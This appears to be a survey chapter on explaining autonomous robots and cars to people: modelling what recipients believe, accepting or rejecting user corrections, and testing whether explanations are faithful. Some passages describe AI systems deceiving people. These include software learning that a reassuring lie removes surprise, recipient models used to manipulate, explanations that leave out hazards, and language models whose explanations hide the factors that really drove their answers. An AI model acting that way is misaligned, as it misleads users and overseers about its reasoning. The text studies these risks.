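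Sixteen people then took part in a simulated drive. They watched a video during the drive and counted the people in it, so that they would pay as little attention to the road as real passengers might. In one situation, the car slowed down in a forest because a deer was behind a tree. In the other, it stopped at a green light because it had received information about an approaching emergency vehicle. After each situation, participants described what had happened. They then saw a picture of nine elements, removed the ones they didn't need, and described the situation again. The most important elements were the objects the car had recognised and their predicted movement. Participants were least likely to keep the symbols showing which sensor the information came from.

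Participants also described how they thought an autonomous car works. No component appeared in more than 63% of the descriptions, and many appeared in 13% or fewer. Some participants overestimated the car, saying for example that it could "foresee dangers". Wiegand and colleagues compared these descriptions with the experts' model to define a *target model*, which is what passengers should ideally understand. It contains the components that both groups mentioned, except those that participants considered less important, such as maps.

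Participants understood the situations significantly better after seeing the picture, which is unsurprising because it showed them the deer. No comparison group saw a different explanation.

A target model is useful for choosing what to teach people, but a car that used it as a recipient model would wrongly assume that its passengers already understood everything it was supposed to tell them. Watching passengers drive their own cars wouldn't provide a recipient model either. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* points out that people's behaviour shows how they would do a task, but not how they expect the robot to do it.

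### Starting from an assumption

The simplest option is to assume a shared starting point, such as the blueprint of the damaged building. The rescue robot can then treat everything it has discovered since, and hasn't yet reported, as unknown to the commander. It needs only the blueprint and a log of its discoveries and messages. This approach fails if the commander hears about a blocked corridor from a firefighter. The rescue experiments in the previous section couldn't reveal this weakness, because the researchers gave participants the old map themselves.

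Making a profile for each group of users takes more work, because the builder has to interview or test a sample of each group and the system has to identify which group a new user belongs to. Wiegand and colleagues suggest adapting explanations to the user's expertise, but their results also show how much people within a group can differ. Even the most frequently mentioned component was missing from 37% of the descriptions, although some of the participants who left it out may have known about it.

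In *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) avoid surveys by assuming that the user has a simplified version of the robot's model. In their example, a Mars rover can sample a rock only if its battery is above 75%, so it recharges at its base before driving to the rock. The user may not know about some of the battery limits or the rover's storage space. The software generates the possible versions of the user's model by leaving out different combinations of these facts.

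If the user asks "Why don't you go straight to the rock?", the foil shows that the user has one of the six versions in which going straight there would work. The software doesn't have to find out which one, because an explanation that works for the most simplified of the six also works for the others, which contain the same facts and more. The rover can therefore tell any of these users that it needs a 75% charge to take a sample.

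A question can also show how much detail the user wants. In one demonstration, a Fetch robot puts away groceries but asks a person to put the sugar jar on a high shelf. When a beginner asks why the robot doesn't do this itself, it answers that it can't reach the shelf. When an expert suggests a particular grip, the robot explains that it would hit the table if it gripped the jar that low.

The software was also tested on five standard planning domains, with 30 problems in each. In rover problems with four foils, correcting everything the user might not know would have required 193 changes to the user's model on average. The smallest sufficient explanation required 11 changes and took 204 seconds to find. A faster, approximate search took 49 seconds, and its explanations were only slightly longer. These tests measured the explanations' size and the search's speed, and didn't involve users.

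The method assumes that the user's beliefs are incomplete but not false. A user who thinks a blocked road is open doesn't fit this assumption. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* suggests that the software can still show this user why the foil would fail, but should also let them ask about any step in the robot's plan that looks wrong. The extreme case of incomplete beliefs is a user who knows nothing about the task. Assuming this requires no data about the user, but it leads to the longest explanations.

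### Learning from answers and surprise

A system can also start with several possible versions of the person's beliefs and change their probabilities during a conversation. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, do this with software called Persona. Suppose a user accepts a statement A with probability p. Persona updates the probability of each version m as follows:

- If A is true in m: new P(m) = p × P(m) / P(A)
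- If A is false in m: new P(m) = (1 − p) × P(m) / (1 − P(A))

Here P(A) is the total probability, before the update, of all versions in which A is true. In the paper's example, there are eight versions, each with a probability of 0.125. The software makes an argument that is true in two of them, and the user's response implies a probability of 0.67 for it. Those two versions rise to 0.335 each, and the other six fall to 0.055 each. The user then makes a counterargument that has a probability of 0.9 and is true in two of the other six versions. These two rise to 0.45 each, and the first two fall to 0.038 each.

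People report confidence differently, and they tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. Persona therefore learns two settings for each person and uses them to convert that person's stated confidence into a probability. One is the confidence they express when the chances are even, and the other is how strongly they distort higher and lower probabilities.

Tang and colleagues analysed conversations with 184 people about whether a fictional venue was suitable for a company event. In each round, participants rated their confidence in the software's argument, chose one of three counterarguments and ranked four possible views of the venue. Persona used the earlier rounds to predict the next ranking. In rounds two to four, but not in round five, its predictions were significantly better with personal settings than with one setting for everyone. Personal settings were no better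 than an update without any conversion at estimating how strongly people believed individual arguments.

A passenger is unlikely to rate every sentence the car says on a five-point scale, so the software would have to turn ordinary speech into logical statements, which Tang and colleagues leave to future work. They tested whether Persona estimated people's views correctly, but not whether those estimates led to better explanations. *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations* (Gyevnar, 2024) proposes a driverless car that updates an estimate of the passenger's knowledge as they talk, but the work up to then had mostly been about choosing which causes to mention.

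The most expensive option in terms of data doesn't represent beliefs at all. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, ask people which of a robot's steps surprise them, before and after they read various messages. Software learns from these labels to predict which steps a new user will find surprising, then chooses the set of messages that minimises

cost of the messages + α × number of surprising steps

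where α sets how much a surprising step matters compared with the cost of a message.

They tested this with a warehouse robot that takes fragile boxes to an inspection station before delivering them. They recruited 45 people online and excluded seven who found nothing surprising in the first run, which came before any explanation. A decision tree trained on the other 38 people's labels scored 0.935 on labels it hadn't seen. This score is hard to judge on its own, because a tree that always predicted "not surprising" would also do well if surprises were rare.

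The tree predicted that users would understand the detour if the robot told them only that fragile boxes need inspection. They could work out that this box must be fragile. A complete explanation, as defined in the previous section, would also have had to state that the box was fragile.

However, the participants had all read the same instructions, so they started with similar beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting a more varied population into groups and training a separate predictor for each.

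| Method | Data needed | Tests so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | What the person was given, and a log of changes and messages | Rescue simulations with human participants | The person may have learned something elsewhere |
| Group profile | Interviews or tests with each group | Wiegand and colleagues measured one group's beliefs, but didn't test a profile | People in a group differ |
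| Simplified system model | A list of facts the person may not know, and a foil | Planning problems and a robot demonstration, without a user study | False beliefs don't fit |
| Inference from dialogue | Replies, with a measure of confidence | 184 people discussing a fictional venue | Ordinary speech is harder to interpret |
| Learned surprise | Many people's reactions to steps and messages | Three simulated tasks, and 38 people judging a warehouse robot | New users may differ from earlier ones |

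### Eight possible commanders

All of these methods leave some doubt about what the recipient believes. If a system is unsure whether the recipient holds each of k beliefs, there are 2ᵏ possible combinations, which is eight for three beliefs and 1,024 for ten.

Suppose a rescue robot takes a route that looks best only to someone who knows three things: the east corridor is blocked, the stairs are unsafe, and a collapsed wall has opened a new passage. The commander may have heard about each of them over the radio, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If these are independent, we can find the probability of any combination by multiplying p for each fact the commander knows and 1 − p for each one they don't. The likeliest of the eight possible commanders knows all three facts, with a probability of

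0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336

A robot that planned its explanation around the commander's most likely beliefs would therefore say nothing and leave the commander puzzled about two-thirds of the time.

A better measure is the total probability of the possible recipients for whom an explanation works. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this the explanation's robustness in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*.

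| What the robot tells the commander | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.336 |
| The new passage | 0.56 |
| The new passage and the unsafe stairs | 0.8 |
| All three facts | 1 |

Beliefs are often not independent. A commander who missed one radio message because of a flat battery probably missed the others too. The chance that they know all three facts could then be as high as 0.6, but the chance that they know none would also be higher than the 0.024 we get by multiplying the separate probabilities.

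### Telling everything or asking first

An explanation with a robustness of 1 works for every possible recipient, but it can repeat facts the recipient already knows. Our commander knows 2.1 of the three facts on average, and Sreedharan and colleagues warn that redundant information can annoy people and may reduce their trust in the robot.

The software can find such an explanation without checking all 2ᵏ recipients. It builds two extreme versions of the recipient model, one in which the task is as easy as the doubtful beliefs allow and one in which it is as hard as they allow. If the robot's plan works in the hardest version, it works in all of them. If it is also the best plan in the easiest version, where every alternative has its best chance, no alternative can beat it in the others. With 16 possible recipients, this method took 292 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for checking them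 one at a time. With two, both methods took about 11 seconds.

The robot can also ask a question first. In one of their examples, it asks whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. The commander says yes, so the plan looks best in every remaining version, and the robot has nothing more to explain.

In 15 simulated problems, asking first shortened the explanation from 3.7 corrections to 3.3 on average, but required 1.7 questions. Working out the questions and explanation took 113 seconds on average, compared with 69 seconds for an explanation without questions. A quicker method guesses what the person believes where it is unsure, finds an explanation and then checks the guesses with the person. It found its first solution in 17 seconds on average. The simulated recipients always answered correctly, but real people may not.

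These figures suggest that asking about one belief at a time rarely saves much time. "Did you know that the stairs are unsafe?" takes as long to say as "The stairs are unsafe", and gives the commander the same information. A question is more valuable if one answer reveals several beliefs. Suppose there are six facts on an updated map, and a 60% chance that the commander has read it. Telling them everything takes six corrections. If the robot asks about the map first, it has to give the six corrections only 40% of the time, or 2.4 on average, so asking is worthwhile if the question takes less time than 3.6 corrections. The answer may also show that the commander knows something the robot doesn't.

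Questions also raise an ethical problem, which Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that asks what people know in order to say as little as possible can exploit their ignorance. If the commander doesn't know that the robot's route passes a gas leak, the route may look fine without any explanation, and the search for the shortest explanation will omit the leak. This is another reason to keep a list of safety facts that the robot always mentions.

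### Explaining to several people at once

The same method can produce one explanation for a whole team. The software treats beliefs that everyone shares as certain and beliefs that only some people hold as doubtful. In a second demonstration by Sreedharan and colleagues, a robot has to collect tools from a worker inside the building, while a commander supervises from outside. The worker and the commander both have false beliefs about two of the paths, and the worker also wrongly thinks a third path is blocked. The robot gives both people the same three corrections, although the commander needs only two.

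The extra correction gives the team a common picture, which helps if they have to coordinate. Separate explanations are shorter for each person, but they can confuse people who compare them and find different reasons. The combined model can also include people who don't exist, which may make the explanation longer than the real team needs. For example, if one team member knows only about the stairs and another knows only about the corridor, the model also allows for someone who knows about neither.

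### Can language models infer beliefs?

Language models could make it much easier to find out what the recipient believes, because they can interpret an ordinary question without a list of possible beliefs written in advance. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, a language model replaces the fixed dialogue rules that an earlier method used to infer beliefs. Whether this works depends on the language model's *theory of mind*, its ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people and predict their behaviour.

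In a typical test, a character puts something away and leaves the room, and someone else moves it. The model has to predict where the character will look for it. The character is in essentially the same situation as the user who thinks there is a cold drink in the refrigerator because they didn't see their brother take it.

Hieu Minh Nguyen surveys tests of theory of mind in language models in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Models such as GPT-4 performed about as well as children aged seven to ten in one study, and as well as adults on some standard tasks in another. One study found that models did better than people on questions involving beliefs about beliefs, six levels deep. But most models did badly compared with people on tests designed to be hard, and simple trick versions of the questions confused them. In the same volume, Muchovej and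 colleagues argue from tests of GPT-4o that language models lack core features of theory of mind.

These models are old by late-2026 standards, and Nguyen notes that larger models and better prompts had already improved the results. Current models may well handle the stories easily. However, a story normally includes the facts the model needs, such as who was in the room, whereas a robot may have to guess from a single question what the user saw. Nguyen also warns that most of these tests consist of questions and answers, which may have been in the models' training data.

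Results from a related task suggest how much accuracy can fall in real conversations. Researchers trained simple classifiers to read users' characteristics from a language model's internal activity. The classifiers were almost perfect at first, but averaged 80% accuracy on real human conversations. If a model judged beliefs with the same accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get all three of the commander's beliefs right only 51% of the time.

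A system can still use such guesses to choose which true statements to make. A wrong guess then leads to an irrelevant answer, but not a false one.

*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) rejects recipient models for handovers because they would rest on "an unverifiable estimate". Its software combines the user's report with automatically recorded data into one account of the task, and tracks where the information came from. This is sensible when nobody knows who will take over. But "unverifiable" is too strong in general, because Tang and colleagues compared their estimates with people's own rankings, and a system can often check a belief by asking. The account of the task may also be long, and someone still has to decide what to put first.

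### Stereotypes, outdated estimates and privacy

A group profile can easily become a stereotype. If a car treats older passengers as beginners, a 75-year-old engineer will get explanations that leave out the technical reason, and may have no way of knowing that other passengers hear more. The system should base its estimate on what the person has said or done in this task, and use the group only as a starting point. *Mind Modeling* (2026) recommends keeping several explanations for the same behaviour and revising them as evidence accumulates. A passenger who asks about the route twice might not know about a traffic jam, might doubt the traffic report, or might not have heard the first answer. Each possibility calls for a different reply, and the label "beginner" doesn't describe any of them well.

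Telling a person something they already know takes a few seconds, whereas leaving out a fact they don't know may make them misunderstand the whole plan. It is therefore safer for a system to mention hazards that the person may already know about, and to risk leaving out only minor details.

Estimates also go out of date, because people learn, forget and talk to each other. A record that the system told the user about the inspection rule doesn't prove that the user listened, or still remembers it a month later. The system should store the date and source of each estimate, and lower its confidence as time passes. It also needs to identify who is asking, since a household robot may have explained something to one member of the family and not to another. Persona's update adapts quickly, because the probability of a statement after the update depends only on the latest response to it, but this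 also means that one careless answer can outweigh everything the person said before.

A recipient model raises a privacy problem because it records what someone knows and believes. Nguyen's survey describes language models that can infer a writer's age, gender, education and social status even from anonymised text, and such inferences become more accurate as a conversation continues. Advanced models might also infer more sensitive beliefs and preferences from harmless remarks.

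A recipient model can also help a system manipulate people. Tang and colleagues plan to use theirs to generate more persuasive arguments. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues point out that their method doesn't require the messages to be true, so software could learn that a reassuring lie removes more surprise than the real reason. Builders should allow only messages that the system's records and models support.

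Explaining a route doesn't require knowing a passenger's age or education. The car can store the fact that the passenger has heard about the jam and delete it at the end of the journey. If it keeps anything longer, such as a preference for short explanations, the passenger should be able to see, correct and remove it.

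## Settling disagreements in which the system may be wrong

Basic model reconciliation corrects only the person's beliefs, which is risky when the system relies on sensors. A robot whose camera has missed a cup will try to correct a user who can see the cup. The robot's explanation is still useful, because the user can learn from it which of the robot's beliefs is wrong. But the robot also needs a way to accept the user's correction, and some protection against corrections that are wrong.

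### Five mismatches and where to look for them

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, by Britt Besch and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, describes a robot that can accept corrections. The robot is a wheelchair with a lightweight arm and gripper, for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the arm, and when the gripper comes near an object, the robot offers to complete an action such as grasping it. If it doesn't offer the action the user expected, the user can ask why.

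The robot has three models in which to look for the reason:

- The object database lists the types of object it can recognise.
- The world model lists the particular objects it has currently located.
- The action model lists the actions it can carry out now and those that are blocked, with the precondition each blocked action is missing.

Besch and colleagues sort mismatches into four kinds, according to whether they concern objects or actions and whether they involve the robot's general knowledge or the current scene. They add a fifth category for questions that rest on no real mismatch. A language model picks out the action and the object in the user's question, then compares them with the robot's models in a fixed order and stops as soon as it finds a reason.

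| Step | Check | Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The object is not in the database | Unknown object | The user wants to grasp a toy pineapple |
| 2 | The action is available now | No real mismatch | The user asks why the robot can't grasp an apple, but it can |
| 3 | The object is not in the world model | Object not seen | The user asks about a purple mug that the robot hasn't located |
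| 4 | The action is blocked | Missing precondition | The robot can't pour because, according to its model, it isn't holding the thermos |
| 4 | The action is neither available nor blocked | Untrained action | The user wants the robot to cut an apple |

Checking early whether the action is available is sensible, because the software might otherwise explain a problem that doesn't exist. But the search has two weaknesses. First, it returns only one mismatch, so a user whose mug is out of view and whose thermos isn't in the gripper will hear only about the mug and have to ask again. Second, it assumes an action is untrained when it finds no entry, so if the language model fails to match the user's words to a blocked action, the robot will wrongly say it never learned that action.

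*Explainability in Automated Driving* divides mismatches differently. Either the car's behaviour contradicts what the driver expects of the car, or something in the scene contradicts what the driver expects of the world. This distinction helps in choosing what to explain, but not in determining whether the driver or the car has misjudged the road.

### The greenish cup

Suppose the user asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup". The exchange then goes like this:

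1. The language model matches the phrase to "green_mug" in the object database, so the robot knows this type of object.
2. Grasping the mug is not among the available actions, and the world model contains no green mug. The robot explains that it hasn't located one.
3. The user replies that the cup is there.
4. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, looks for the cup in the camera image. If it finds the cup, it suggests how to move the wheelchair for a clearer view, so that the robot's usual detector can locate it.
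5. If the model can't find the cup, or moving doesn't help, the software adds the cup to the world model on the user's word. The user steers the gripper towards the cup to give the robot its position.
6. The robot now offers to grasp the cup.

Besch and colleagues demonstrated such an exchange on the real robot, leaving out the search of the camera image, and the robot then grasped the cup.

In the full procedure, the robot checks again with its own sensors before it relies on the user. Even then, the user has to show the robot where the cup is, and a mistake would do little harm because the gripper would just close on air.

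The software is less careful with preconditions. If the robot has recorded the microwave as closed and the user objects, "But the microwave is open!", it changes the record to "open" without checking the camera image. The user will usually be right, but someone in a wheelchair may see the door at an awkward angle and misjudge it. The robot could then push a full mug against the closed door. Checking the image first, as it does for the cup, would be a simple improvement.

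Users can correct only what the robot believes about the current scene. Telling the robot that it can cut apples doesn't give it the skill, and teaching it a new object or action often requires an expert.

### What forty test cases can show

In the main evaluation, the team ran 40 episodes three times each on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot with the same models. Each episode had a photograph, a matching world model and a question from a user, and some also had a follow-up objection. One of the researchers and a language model both judged the answers, and the scores are the average of their verdicts.

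| Task | Episodes | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that an object is missing from the world model | 13 | 100% |
| Explain which precondition is missing | 11 | 78.8% |
| The same, with a dictionary of internal names | 11 | 92.4% |
| Suggest how to move the wheelchair | 16 | 78.1% |

Most of the mistakes about preconditions seemed to come from odd names in the robot's database. It listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. A dictionary of such names raised the score by nearly 14 percentage points.

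That is only four or five more correct answers out of 33. The team also wrote the dictionary after inspecting the failures and then tested it on the same episodes, so the gain might be smaller in a new kitchen. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a robot that failed in one scene out of five would still get 13 scenes right in a row about 5% of the time, and repeating the same scenes adds little. The same language model wrote and judged the answers, although its verdicts agreed closely with the researcher's.

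For comparison, Besch and colleagues gave the same language model the photograph, the question and a general description of the robot, but nothing from the robot's models. It did considerably worse on all three tasks. This is unsurprising for the explanations, because a photograph of an open microwave doesn't show that the robot has recorded it as closed. Still, the result is a useful warning to builders who hope a good vision model can explain a robot just from what the robot sees.

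The test therefore shows that the software can usually find the right entry in the robot's models and put it into words. It had no users, so it can't show whether people recognise the robot's mistake from the explanation, or how often their corrections are right. Changes to the world model weren't scored in the episodes and appear only in the demonstration. The robot also can't yet handle several objects of the same type, so it can't answer "Why can't you open the second drawer?"

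### When each side knows part of the answer

The wheelchair robot waits for its user to ask. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a robot that can also start the conversation, and assumes that neither side knows everything. For example, when a person and a robot prepare a dinner party together, the person might know that a guest is vegetarian, and the robot might know that the oven is broken.

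Each side has a plan and an expectation of what the other will do. The aim is to find the explanations, in both directions, that minimise

d(what the person expects of the robot, the robot's plan) + d(what the robot expects of the person, the person's plan)

where d measures how far apart two plans are. The conversation can stop when both distances are below a small threshold.

If the person does something the robot didn't predict, such as leaving the roast in the refrigerator, the robot describes what it expected and what happened, and asks for the reason. A language model then works out whether the robot or the person is missing a fact. If the robot is missing it, the robot updates its model and reports the change. Otherwise, it tells the person the fact. The person then repeats the point back, which can reveal a misunderstanding that an "OK" would hide.

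The formula rewards agreement whether or not the shared belief is true. If the person and the robot both wrongly believe that the oven works, they can predict each other perfectly, but dinner will still be cold. The experiment that Moorman and colleagues propose would also avoid the hardest disagreements. Both sides would start with correct but incomplete facts that together make up the truth, so neither would have to withdraw a belief. In the cup example, by contrast, the user and the robot contradict each other. The paper reports no results yet.

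### Two formal treatments

Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, set out precise rules for a dialogue in which the robot doesn't know the person's beliefs at the start. In each round, the robot proposes its plan with a set of corrections, and the person has four possible replies:

- The plan is now the best one.
- Some of the corrections are things the person already knew.
- The plan can't work, for a reason the person gives.
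- The person has a shorter plan.

In their example, block A is on top of block B, and the goal is to have B on top of A. The person suggests simply stacking B on A. The robot replies that it must be holding B first. The person adds a step to pick up B, and the robot replies that it can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. The person now agrees with the robot's four-step plan. The person still has a false belief about unstacking blocks, but neither side notices because it doesn't affect this task.

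In tests on standard planning problems, with a program simulating the person, the dialogues lasted one to seven rounds. They often took longer to compute than explanations from methods that are given the person's beliefs in advance, because both sides have to replan during the dialogue.

In Ho and Tran's method, the person and the robot both speak, but only the person's model changes. When the person offers a shorter plan, the robot looks for the reason the plan fails in its own model and sends that reason back as a correction. It does the same when its model is wrong. For example, a wheelchair robot that had failed to register the thermos in its gripper would tell the user that it must grasp the thermos before pouring. Ho and Tran assume that both sides are truthful, but a truthful speaker can still be mistaken. A builder could adapt the method by having the robot check the disputed fact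 with its sensors before it replies.

*Self-Explanation in Systems of Systems* (Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler, 2022) gives a more general framework. According to Akbari and Drechsler's summary, it treats the explainer, the recipient and the component that produces the explanation as separate entities, and covers how to resolve inconsistent beliefs among them. The framework has no experimental evaluation. Alkhiyami and colleagues built on the idea with their wind-turbine algorithm. Their algorithm removes only the explainer's assumptions, so it can't show which side is wrong.

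The same logic can still help to settle a dispute. In the cup example, these three statements can't all be true:

- The cup is in front of the robot.
- The world model doesn't contain the cup.
- The world model contains everything in front of the robot.

The software can confirm what the world model contains by looking it up. So either the user is wrong about the cup, or the robot is wrong to assume that it has located everything in front of it. Logic alone can't determine which is wrong, but it does identify what to check next. A good way to check is to move the wheelchair and look behind other objects.

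### A correction that was wrong

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus and that nobody crashed. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause, but the car was right to stop and the assistant's answer was wrong.

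In December 2025, after incidents with school buses, Waymo told the US road-safety regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. In November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 of the company's vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Companies do not intend their vehicles to follow such advice blindly. Waymo (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend, and writes that the car remains in control and keeps using its other information. Aurora says that its self-driving truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. That is a good rule for a suggested route around roadworks, but it is less helpful when the advice is about a fact on which safety depends, because driving past the bus may look safe to a car that has accepted that the bus's signals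 are off.

### When to accept a correction

A system should accept a correction if the expected cost of accepting it is lower than the expected cost of rejecting it. Let p be the probability that the person is right, A the cost of accepting a wrong correction, and R the cost of rejecting a right one. The system should accept if

p > A / (A + R)

For the greenish cup, rejecting a right correction leaves the user without a drink, while accepting a wrong one wastes a few seconds. If the first mistake is ten times as bad as the second, the robot should accept the correction whenever p, the probability that it is right, is above 1/11, or about 9%. At the school bus, rejecting a right answer causes a short delay, while accepting a wrong one could kill a child. Even if that is only 1,000 times as bad, and it is surely worse, p has to be above 99.9%.

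To estimate p, the system has to combine the person's answer with its own evidence. Suppose a car is 90% sure that a bus's signals are active. Assistants answer "No" for 98% of buses with inactive signals, but also, by mistake, for 2% of those with active ones. After a "No", the probability that the assistant is right is

(0.1 × 0.98) / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.84

This probability is more than high enough to act on when a mistake would affect only a cup, but it is far too low when a school bus is involved. Another "No" from an independent assistant would raise it to 99.6%, which still isn't enough, and two assistants looking at the same unclear image wouldn't be independent anyway. The car should wait until the stop arms fold away or until it has much better evidence.

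These numbers are invented, and a real system would seldom know such numbers precisely. The comparison still suggests that, as a rule, a system should readily accept corrections that make it more cautious and demand strong evidence for those that make it less cautious. For example, it should stop at once when someone says, "Stop, there's someone behind you."

Whether the system or the person has better evidence depends on what they disagree about. The user of the wheelchair robot can see the table from another angle and knows what is in the cupboards. On preferences, such as which mug to use, the robot should accept what the user says. The robot usually has better evidence about its battery charge and the commands its software sent. A remote assistant may understand an odd traffic situation better than the car does, but sees only what the car transmits.

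### Catching bad corrections

Sometimes the person is right but the software misinterprets what they said. A language model that mistakes the cabinet for a bag could change the wrong object's record. The robot can catch many such errors by telling the person what it changed, as in the design by Moorman and colleagues: "I have now recorded the cabinet as open."

If the person may be mistaken, the system should treat the correction as provisional. It can store the old value with the new one, along with the person's name and the time of the correction, and restore the old value if its sensors contradict the correction. If a robot's gripper closes on air where the cup should be, the robot should remove the cup from its world model and tell the user. Corrections about the scene should also expire, because a microwave that was open at noon may be closed by one o'clock.

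A malicious correction can look like an honest one. A robot that takes spoken corrections from anyone might accept a visitor's false claim that the hob is off, so it needs to identify the speaker and check what that person may change. Nobody should be able to change certain settings by voice, such as the limit on how hard the arm can push. Even the rule about cautious corrections can be abused, since a prankster could keep a car from moving by repeatedly warning it about people who aren't there.

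Companies can also screen the people who give advice. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) lists driving licences, criminal background checks, drug tests and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Screening should keep out most people who are unqualified or mean harm, but a qualified person can still give a wrong answer.

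The system also needs to record the source of each correction so that it can explain itself later. Suppose the wheelchair robot pushes a mug against the closed microwave door and the user asks why. Its world model now records only that the door is open, so it would answer, "I moved forward because the door was open." This answer is inaccurate and hides where the belief came from. If the robot had recorded the source, it could say, "You told me the door was open. I had recorded it as closed, but I changed that without checking."

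## Testing whether an explanation is true and understood

A single overall mark would not show what is wrong with the wheelchair robot's sentence, "I moved forward because the door was open." The sentence is faithful, because the robot did act on a record of an open door, but it is inaccurate, because the door was closed. Its effect on the user depends on their view of the door. A user who can see it clearly will realise that the robot's record is wrong, while others will come away with a false belief.

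Anyone judging a finished system therefore needs three separate results:

| Question | Evidence | Result for the robot's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it faithful to the system? | What the robot does when a tester changes its record to "closed" | Pass, if the robot then stays where it is |
| Is it accurate about the world? | The real door | Fail |
| Does the recipient end with better beliefs? | What the user predicts or decides before and after hearing it | Depends on the user's view |

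The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect explanations from the system, including some from emergencies and sensor failures, and sort them by type of question.
2. Split each explanation into claims about the system ("my detector's alarm made me brake") and claims about the world ("a person was there").
3. Test the claims about the system by changing something and running it again, and check the claims about the world against independent evidence.
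4. Give the explanations to the people they are meant for, and test what those people can then predict or decide.
5. Report the three results separately for each type of question, along with how often the system said it didn't know. Otherwise a system could get a perfect score by answering only the easy questions.

### Checking claims about the world

Evidence that an explanation is accurate has to come from outside the system, because the system's log repeats the system's mistakes. Testers can get this evidence easily in a test kitchen or on a test track, where they place the cups and dummy pedestrians themselves. On public roads, they need other recordings or witnesses.

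Small tests can be misleading. If a system makes no false statements in 100 tests, its true error rate could still be about 3%, and it takes about 300 tests without an error to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%. The test sites also have to resemble the places where people will use the system. The alarms of the pedestrian detector described earlier were right far more often outside a school than on a quiet road, so results from the school would be a poor estimate of their accuracy on the road.

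### Planting a known cause

Faithfulness is harder to test, because nobody can look up the real reason for a decision and compare it with the explanation. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the lack of a directly observable gold standard a fundamental challenge. Testers can instead supply the reason themselves. For example, they can send a car a false report of a jam when it has no other reason to leave the motorway, then check whether its explanation for leaving mentions the report.

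*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a simple version for language models. The tester adds a factor to a question, then records whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the factor. A faithful explanation mentions it if and only if it changed the decision. Here are some invented results for 200 questions:

| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation doesn't mention it |
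|---|---|---|
| The factor changed the decision | 60 | 20 |
| The factor didn't change the decision | 30 | 90 |

The score is the correlation between the two:

(60 × 90 − 20 × 30) / √(80 × 120 × 90 × 110) ≈ 0.49

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that whether a factor was mentioned was unrelated to its influence. Counting only the first row would give 75% and ignore the 30 false mentions. A system could score 100% on that row by listing every factor it had received.

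The method works only if the planted cause affects the decision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that better language models are less influenced by misleading hints, so tests that rely on such hints become less informative as models improve. People testing a car can avoid this problem by planting causes that *should* affect its decisions, such as a traffic jam or a closed lane.

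### Changing the factor in the explanation

Testers can also start from the explanation. If the explanation is that the car left the motorway because of a jam, they remove the jam report, keep everything else the same and run the decision again. If the explanation is true, the car should now stay on the motorway.

A backup reason can spoil this test. If the tank is also low, the tester has to keep the fuel rule from firing, as in the definition of an actual cause. The tester also has to change factors that the explanation *doesn't* mention, because otherwise the test can't show whether the explanation left something out.

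Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, do both for language models. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's symptoms or a person's income, and rewrites the question with one concept removed or replaced. The model under test answers each version 50 times. For each concept, the researchers then estimate two numbers:

- its real effect, which is how far the distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes
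- its claimed effect, which is how often the explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer

The faithfulness score is the correlation between them. The team tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

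These models are old, and their ranking is uncertain because there were so few questions. On the social bias questions, the plausible range was 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

The individual examples are more useful than the scores. In one medical question, about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect. In another question, the models had to say whether a rich man or a low-income man helping with a bake sale was incompetent. They nearly always answered that it was impossible to tell, and the two GPT models gave the ambiguity of the question as the reason. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. Those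 references had evidently contributed to the models' caution, probably because of safety training.

GPT-3.5 had the highest score on the social bias questions, but its explanations left out the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. A buyer who looked only at the scores might choose the model with the more harmful omissions.

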